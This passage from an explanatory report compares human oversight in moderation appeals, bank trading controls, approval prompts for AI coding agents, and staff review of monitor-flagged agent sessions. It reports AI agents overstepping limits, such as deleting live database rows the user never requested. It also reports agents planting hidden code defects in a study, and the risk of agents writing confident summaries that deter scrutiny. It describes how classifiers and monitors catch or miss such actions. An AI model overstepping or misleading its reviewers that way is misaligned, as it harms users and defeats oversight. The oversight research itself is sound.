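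Meta says people will keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Reviewers who handle appeals start from a decision that another person or an AI has already made. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed the AI's bad advice less often when they had to give their own answer before seeing it. Platforms could apply this to appeals by hiding the original decision until the reviewer has judged the post.

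Appeals also can't replace routine review as a source of training data. Meta has long trained its software on reviewers' labels of ordinary cases. If most labels came from appeals, they would cover few of the harmful posts the software had left up, because people whose posts stay up have no reason to appeal. To find those posts, Meta would still need people to review a random sample of posts that nobody had flagged.

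## Trading desks deciding whether to stop orders

Banks and brokers run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. If an order breaks a soft limit, the trader gets a warning and can override it. If it breaks a hard limit, the software cancels the order and the trader can't override that. After a soft-limit warning, the order is held until the trader responds, so the trader usually has time to read the warning. Once an order reaches the market, trading continues by default, and any loss can grow until somebody intervenes.

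### How a $58 million sale became $444 billion

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost second by second.

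The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a stock index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion. The trader checked its value, but in a field whose data feed was down. Without a price, the software multiplied the units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

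At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without looking at the rest. The trader chose to override. The only warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it reported only that the total could not be found. A trader who scrolled through all 711 lines would have seen hundreds of warnings about individual orders but not the $444 billion total.

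The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, giving final confirmation of 291 orders worth about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the amount the trader intended to sell. Orders began to reach the bank's trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two pop-ups together.

The FCA rightly criticizes the design of the first pop-up. But the trader also approved the second one, which was short and gave the correct total for the remaining orders, so a shorter list of warnings might not have been enough.

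| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The orders add up to the original 349. Their values add up to $1.4 billion less than $444 billion. That shortfall matches the amount Citigroup sold, though rounding could account for some of it.

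According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 warnings concerned hard limits. These limits cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but London had no hard limit on a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a basket limit in 2013, which was $4 billion by 2022. The London basket was 111 times that amount. A hard limit suits this kind of mistake better than it suited the drug interaction in the Pennsylvania trial, because a desk like this has hardly any legitimate reason to sell $4 billion of shares in one basket. Citigroup added a basket limit in London 11 days after the error.

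### Fourteen minutes of selling

The sales ran from 08:56:40 to 09:10:30. The trading algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by then because it was spreading each order over the day. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

In the first six seconds, the system raised 284 alerts, one for each order it had accepted, and the monitoring screen showed that they all came from one trader. The team that normally watched this screen was on scheduled leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the first pop-up, it had handed over to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients. The covering desk escalated neither the 284 alerts nor the suspensions that followed. Its staff did notice the market falling, and they phoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. They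 learned of the bank's part in the fall from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled.

A second monitoring team saw few of the 234 suspension alerts because its software filtered out 226 of them. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the sales had stopped. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake by chance at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected the bank's position to have risen by about $1.1 billion, but it was $800 million in the other direction and growing fast. Finding and cancelling the order took several attempts and three and a half minutes.

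The covering desk had the right alerts but didn't normally deal with orders from the bank's own traders. A desk at Citigroup had also lacked context in May 2018, when a client wanted to move a large shareholding to the bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, quickly split it in two and sent the first part back in time for the closing auction. Nobody had told the desk about the matching sale, and its software neither linked the two orders nor ranked alerts by size. By the time staff saw that the exchange had also rejected the sale, the auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase had pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

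### Knight Capital's wrong diagnosis

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

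Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A change in 2005 had disabled the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, so it no longer stopped when an order was filled. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the server kept sending new orders long after the customers' orders had been filled, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

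Staff could have caught the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, 89 minutes before the open, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so any mention of it was worth questioning, though a reader might not have been alarmed because "disabled" sounds like the right state for an abandoned function.

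Once the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Positions came into the account from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

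Knight's technology team then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so new customer orders set it off there too.

The faulty server was the one that had never received the new code. Removing that code was still an understandable response, because undoing a change is often a sensible first step when software fails on the morning the change goes live. The SEC doesn't say when in the 45 minutes the team removed the code, so we can't tell how much of the loss the removal caused.

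Citigroup's main failure was noticing the problem too late. About ten of the 14 minutes passed before the trader saw that anything was wrong, and an effective alert could have saved most of that time. Knight's staff noticed their problem at the open but misdiagnosed it, so a louder alarm at 9:30 would have helped them much less. They needed a way to stop the router before they understood the fault. The SEC concluded that they should have had clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

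Disconnecting the router before looking for the fault would probably have been the better choice. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran. If staff had thought there was only a 20% chance of a serious fault, and expected to need ten minutes to find it, leaving the router on would have had an expected cost of $20 million. The router handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have hurt customers and lost business, but probably not $20 million worth in ten minutes. Staff couldn't have known the rate of loss at the time, and Knight only realized the full loss when it disposed of the shares, but staff could see that the positions were large and growing.

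Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on the risks of brokers' access to the market. The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders before they reach an exchange, so that a firm doesn't depend on someone spotting them afterwards.

Sometimes the monitor has failed. In May 2021, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The bank's own monitors raised no alert because a software change had accidentally switched off the control that should have detected duplicates. Staff stopped the orders 18 minutes after the exchange noticed. By then Citigroup had sent 1,066,493 orders, which would have taken about half an hour at that rate.

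### Overrides that nobody counted

These cases are a poor guide to how well traders usually respond to warnings. Regulators' notices cover failures, so they rarely include a trader who spots an extra zero and cancels the order. Only a bank's own records could show how often traders catch such errors.

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether overrides of soft limits were appropriate, including in the order system involved in the 2022 error. That November, a trader on the desk that later made the error closed a similar pop-up that had resulted from a real fault. A software update had wrongly put price limits on the orders. The trader said traders often got the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

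That sounds like the conditions for a cry-wolf effect. A data feed was down on the morning of the 2022 error, so the trader may have taken the 711 warnings for more false alarms. Neither regulator establishes this, though, and one trader's remark doesn't show how often traders override warnings. Even an override rate wouldn't show how well they decide. Blind re-review of a sample of flagged orders, including cancelled ones, would come closer.

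People can also weaken a control by changing its settings. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup changed a size limit in a quoting system about 985 times without the approval they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most may have been harmless. The desk that would later cover for the absent team made a more consequential change in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices swing. It loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move, raising the threshold to 15%. That was a reasonable response to a burst of nuisance suspensions, but nobody reviewed the setting for the next two years. On the morning of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

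### A five-second pause

Exchanges can stop trading automatically before anyone has diagnosed a problem. The best-known example comes from the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, explained the pause to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later (Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*).

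The pause was meant to interrupt a chain reaction among stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. If a chain reaction was about to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Meanwhile, traders could still cancel or change their orders and enter new ones, as long as they named a price.

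At 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. A stop order at 1,062 had helped push it down to 1,059, where another stop order pushed it to 1,056. More stop orders were waiting at lower prices. The exchange paused trading. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had recovered to 1,097.

The timing makes it plausible that the pause broke the chain. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. But Duffy was defending his own exchange, and we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without the pause. A price that collapses because buyers briefly disappear may recover anyway.

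Five seconds is also very little time for human judgment. The Irish air traffic controllers needed about that long just to find two converging aircraft on a still image. Many of the buyers who returned were therefore probably computer programs, or people who had already decided what they would pay. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program behind the large sell order that had fed the decline kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on that seller reconsidering. The advisory committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, when traders would have new information to consider.

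### When a pause moves the problem elsewhere

The pause in futures didn't stop trading in individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but orders could go to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price 83 seconds after the slowdown began, and Accenture fell to one cent after 104 seconds. Duffy blamed the lack of coordination between exchanges, but his third example, 3M, doesn't support him. By his own figures, 3M hit its low almost five minutes before New York slowed trading in it.

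It still seems right that fast traders can carry on wherever trading remains open, as *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) also argues. Prices as low as one cent were possible because dealers had left placeholder bids, known as stub quotes, that they never expected anyone to accept. CME Group (2010) called for an end to stub quotes.

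Pauses can cause problems even when they work as designed. When futures trading opened on a falling market in December 2018, CME paused it several times for ten seconds. CME said this prevented even harder falls. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) adds that the exchange rejected orders that had to trade immediately. It also refused some orders from trading programs that were splitting large orders into small slices.

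In June 2010, the SEC approved a trading pause across all exchanges for any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this with price bands, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. A stock can't trade outside a band around its recent average price, and if it stays at the edge for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause it for five minutes. The bands prevent a single order from trading at an absurd price, and the pause gives people a few minutes to look into anything more persistent.

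On August 24, 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth, just when investors most needed to know.

Traders may also rush to sell when they expect a halt. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when a major share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. A trader who fears being unable to sell until the next day has a good reason to sell before the halt, though prices might have fallen anyway.

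CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute trading pause in the company's share-index futures if they move 3.5% within an hour overnight. Two minutes is enough to read an alert and call a colleague, but Citigroup's trader needed longer to find and cancel the mistaken order.

### Cancelling trades to a deadline

If a bad trade gets through, exchange staff can sometimes cancel it as "clearly erroneous". They have to rule quickly, because until they do, neither side knows what it owns. A firm that bought one stock and sold a similar one to balance the risk could be left with only one of the two trades.

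Some exchanges once relied heavily on officials' judgment, while others used fixed price thresholds, according to Hedgeweek. The SEC (2009) announced common rules. An exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last sale by more than 10% for shares under $25, 5% for those between $25 and $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. Staff generally had to begin a review within 30 minutes of the trade and finish it within another 30.

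The rules still let exchanges choose a higher threshold for cancelling trades, and after the flash crash they had to agree on one while investors waited. They settled on 60%, so they cancelled the sale of a $40 share at $15 but let a sale at $17 stand. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010) reports nearly 21,000 cancelled trades.

The SEC (2010) found that investors didn't understand how exchanges had reached this figure, which had added to the confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would stand. The SEC therefore approved fixed thresholds. Exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from the reference price if an event affected five to 19 stocks, and at least 30% away if it affected 20 or more. Staff still had to establish the facts within about half an hour, but they no longer had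 to choose the threshold while knowing who would gain from it.

Fixed thresholds also create problems. A trade 20% from the reference price is cancelled if the event involves 19 stocks but stands if it involves 20. One commenter warned the SEC that a trader might deliberately cause an error in one more stock to trigger the looser rule. Another wanted principles instead of numerical thresholds, especially for rarely traded shares and companies with important news, because a 10% move in those cases may be genuine. Four commenters preferred to correct the price and let the trade stand, which would keep firms from losing one side of a balanced position.

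The exchanges also kept some discretion over the reference price, so a ruling can depend on someone's choice of that price even if the percentage is fixed. BATS argued that this discretion was essential because the last sale is sometimes a bad guide. In a crash, for instance, the last sale may itself be an error.

Price bands have since made most of these rulings unnecessary during normal trading hours. MIAX (2022), an exchange operator, says the bands' designers saw preventing erroneous trades as a key benefit. In September 2022, the SEC approved one exchange's plan to restrict reviews where the bands already give similar protection, and other exchanges adopted the same approach.

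Under Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* policy, a firm usually has 30 minutes to complain, and staff generally rule within 30 minutes of receiving the complaint. Their remaining discretion mostly applies to trades made before the market opens or after it closes. If fewer than five stocks are involved, staff can consider factors such as company news or a system failure. They can also accept a complaint up to an hour after the trade if the price was extreme enough. If they need longer to decide, they have until regular trading starts the next day.

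## People approving the actions of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on its user's computer. A bad command can delete a database or send the user's passwords to a stranger, so agents commonly ask for permission first. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company's agent, Claude Code, can read and search files freely, but by default it had to show the user each command or file change and wait for approval.

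These permission prompts have no deadline. If the user doesn't answer, the agent waits, which is a very safe default. But work stops in the meantime, and a user may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. The Citigroup trader could also have taken longer, but got through two pop-ups in at most 40 seconds.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

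Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports part of the overlap between the testers' decisions and the classifier's, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
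| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. But about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also missed the danger, so fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, though testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work.

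### What would a second human check add?

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed probably looked more harmless to people too.

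Auto mode is more likely to show people commands the classifier blocked than commands it missed. After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed, but it may ask the user for approval. It also returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If every block had gone to a person who could overrule it, and people had answered the same way, the classifier and people together would have stopped only 137 commands, fewer than people stopped on their own. Anthropic avoids some of this risk by never letting auto mode approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server.

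Users may also see many false blocks. In March, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real harmful ones. At those rates, in the million-action example, it would block 83 harmful actions and about 4,000 ordinary ones, so about one block in 50 would be correct.

These calculations don't settle whether a second human check is worthwhile. Nobody told the testers that a classifier had approved or blocked anything. A user who gets two prompts a day, each with a warning attached, might read them much more carefully than someone who has just answered 50. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of limited human attention to argue that a monitor that escalates 500 actions a day can produce worse outcomes than one that escalates five. The experiment's sample is also small, so six out of 116 is compatible with a true rate anywhere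 from about 2% to 11%.

The experiment may also have left out the mistakes that users are best placed to catch. Anthropic's small set in March contained 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them. In most of the misses that staff examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a set of code changes may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people catch at least some mistakes of this kind.

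### Testers with little to lose

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything of their own. Developers working on their own code have more reason to read a prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't mention a deadline, though paid testers may still have wanted to finish quickly. The danger was rare and unannounced, as it usually is at work, and people often miss rare targets even when they know what to look for.

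A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked safe commands. If they blocked 3%, about the share that ordinary users reject, their d′ was about 0.8. If they blocked 14%, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all. Without this figure, the decline over a session is also hard to interpret. If the share of safe commands blocked fell from 3% to 0.5% during the session, a change in the testers' threshold for blocking would explain the whole drop from 17% to 5% in dangerous commands blocked, with no loss of ability to tell the two apart.

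Anthropic, which also sells Claude Code, published the results in the article announcing auto mode as the new default for most individual and team plans. In March it had said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review such changes themselves. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly approving actions doesn't keep people safe. He notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

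Developers on their own projects could easily catch several times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, but they would have to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier.

### When people expect an attack

People catch many more dangerous commands when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share Anthropic's testers caught. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew the game was testing them.

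But players also blocked many safe commands. They blocked a routine command for deleting old build files 45% of the time, and one that set an internal source for software packages 59% of the time. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking at most 20% of the safe commands. Much of their advantage over Anthropic's testers may therefore have come from a greater willingness to block commands, whether safe or not.

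Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which they approved 65% of the time. This command runs the script the project stores under that name, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. Players could see the script in a log just above the prompt. The game had three threats of this kind, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

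*Shall We Approve?* (2026) studies the same difficulty in automated approvers. A command to clear old build files and rebuild a program can be safe in one project and destructive in another, depending on which tools it runs. Approvers that relied on the command's text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm but did not reduce false stops, while observing its actual effects reduced both. A person who sees only the command has the same problem, but results from the game suggest that adding the missing information to a log may not help much.

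Every player was timed, so the game can't show how much time pressure mattered. Players missed more threats toward the end of a run, possibly because they were tired or rushing for points.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured both kinds of error when participants had no deadline. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a day. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

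The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. That may understate their judgment, because one of the actions counted as excessive was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of them approved and many users would welcome. Without that call, they blocked 68% of the excessive actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

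Another 44 people in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven excessive ones. Although the model's precision was 70%, people approved 46% of the excessive actions. They did no better than those who reviewed every action. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words for both groups, so people may not have realized that an escalated action was more likely to be excessive.

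The remaining 35 people wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead, to ask first, or never to do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions that came back to them, and so were less cautious than the other groups. However, Yan assigned some of this group separately to make it large enough. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this.

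### Approving plans and approving steps

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users scrutinize plans more closely than permission prompts.

That is probably true, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Users can reject a plan because they want a different design, even if nothing in it is dangerous. A task also tends to have one plan and many prompts. If each prompt had an independent 3% chance of being rejected, users would reject at least one prompt in 39% of tasks with 16 prompts. As with override rates, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

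Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 65% intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan gives users a good chance to catch a misunderstanding before the agent has spent an hour on the wrong job.

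Approving a plan is much less useful when the agent later departs from it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company. According to a later paper that Passi co-wrote, some developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would not have appeared in any sensible plan, so a person or an automated system still has to check the agent's steps.

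Users can also engage closely with an agent's proposals and still adopt its preferences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to study data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

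The analysts weren't missing errors, since neither option was wrong. But if a coin flip can largely determine what an expert approves, the approval adds little independent judgment. A user who rejects two of an agent's plans and accepts the third may still be choosing only among the agent's ideas.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

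These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. The systems could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance if they flagged sessions in which the classifier had already blocked something.

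Users also choose their mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice will approve actions manually when they work on important live systems, where a mistake does more damage. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and biases the comparison against auto mode.

Manual approval doesn't guarantee that a person saw the harmful command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The figures therefore compare two ways of running Claude Code and don't separately measure how well people decide.

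### Why people approve what they don't understand

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe similar behavior among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They say people approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing. Other users avoid approval prompts by giving the agent full access or writing overly broad rules. OpenAI now lets users send these decisions to a separate reviewing agent.

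OpenAI doesn't say how often each cause is to blame. The distinction matters because a break can help a tired reviewer but not one who can't read the command.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which an agent planted hidden defects in code, gives some support to the expertise explanation. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

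Participants checked the code beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, the participant looked at the evidence and didn't recognize the problem. Many of the less useful checks were generic, such as rerunning the provided example or asking the agent to review its own work.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks.

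Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", and another said they might not even notice it when busy. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and also found that scrutiny varied with time pressure, trust and the stakes. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. These accounts make it plausible that haste has an effect, but none of these studies of agents randomly assigned people to work with or without a deadline.

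Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on people's own descriptions of their habits, and those who know more about security may be more willing to admit to bad ones.

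### Is the design to blame?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents makes good oversight very difficult. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. The evidence they need is scattered through long logs that grow faster than anyone can read them. Over time, users also lose their skill at the work, as Bainbridge warned.

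Mitchell and colleagues add that poor approvals could make future agents harder to supervise. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage users from checking more closely.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, and *Shall We Approve?* shows that a command's text can hide what matters. The evidence for long-term loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it. Individual habits also seem to matter. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of work explained only 2.1%. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes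 to code were also less likely to approve destructive commands.

The paper answers several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. A second objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people rarely read every detail and that an explanation can be wrong. A third is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

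The paper proposes asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, and letting users review related changes together. It also suggests scheduling breaks and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. The paper doesn't test these remedies on coding agents, but other evidence helps to judge some of them.

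Reviewing changes in batches would reduce interruptions, but the user sees each batch only after the agent has done the work. That works for file edits, which are easy to undo, but not for a command that deletes the only copy of something. Breaks might prevent some of the decline over a session, but Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even when fresh. Planted errors look more promising. An employer could use them much as airports do, by occasionally showing developers a fake dangerous command.

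Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person reviewing an agent's work shouldn't be someone who benefits from approving it. But with the usual permission prompt, the user who judges the command is also the one waiting for the job to be done. A separate reviewer would have less reason to hurry the agent along, but would know less about what the user had asked for.

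## People reviewing AI behaviour that a monitor has flagged

When OpenAI's staff use coding agents, a second AI checks what the agents have done and passes worrying sessions to safety and security staff, so the person reviewing a flag isn't always the one waiting for the job. These reviewers see a tiny share of the agents' work, usually after it has happened. They can limit the damage or prevent a repeat, but often can't prevent the first harmful action.

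### A thousand alerts in five months

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time. It had access to each agent's reasoning and commands, and covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes of the session's end.

In the first five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. Many came from staff deliberately provoking the agents to test the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. A safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed the moderate alerts.

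A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Even at half an hour each, reviewing them would take one person less than three and a half hours a day. The American en route centers in the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues averaged 220 conflict alerts an hour in busy periods, so OpenAI's reviewers seem unlikely to tire from the number of moderate alerts alone.

The 30-minute limit runs from the end of a session until the case reaches reviewers, and excludes the time they take to open it and decide. If an agent deletes something in the first minute of a five-hour session, the case could reach a reviewer almost five and a half hours later. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system could eventually check actions before agents take them.

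The total of 1,000 alerts doesn't show how well people judged them. Reviewers could have confirmed 900 or only 100. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

The deliberate tests could also measure the reviewers' performance, much as planted images do for airport screeners, as long as the reviewers couldn't tell which alerts were tests.

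### Four automated layers before a person

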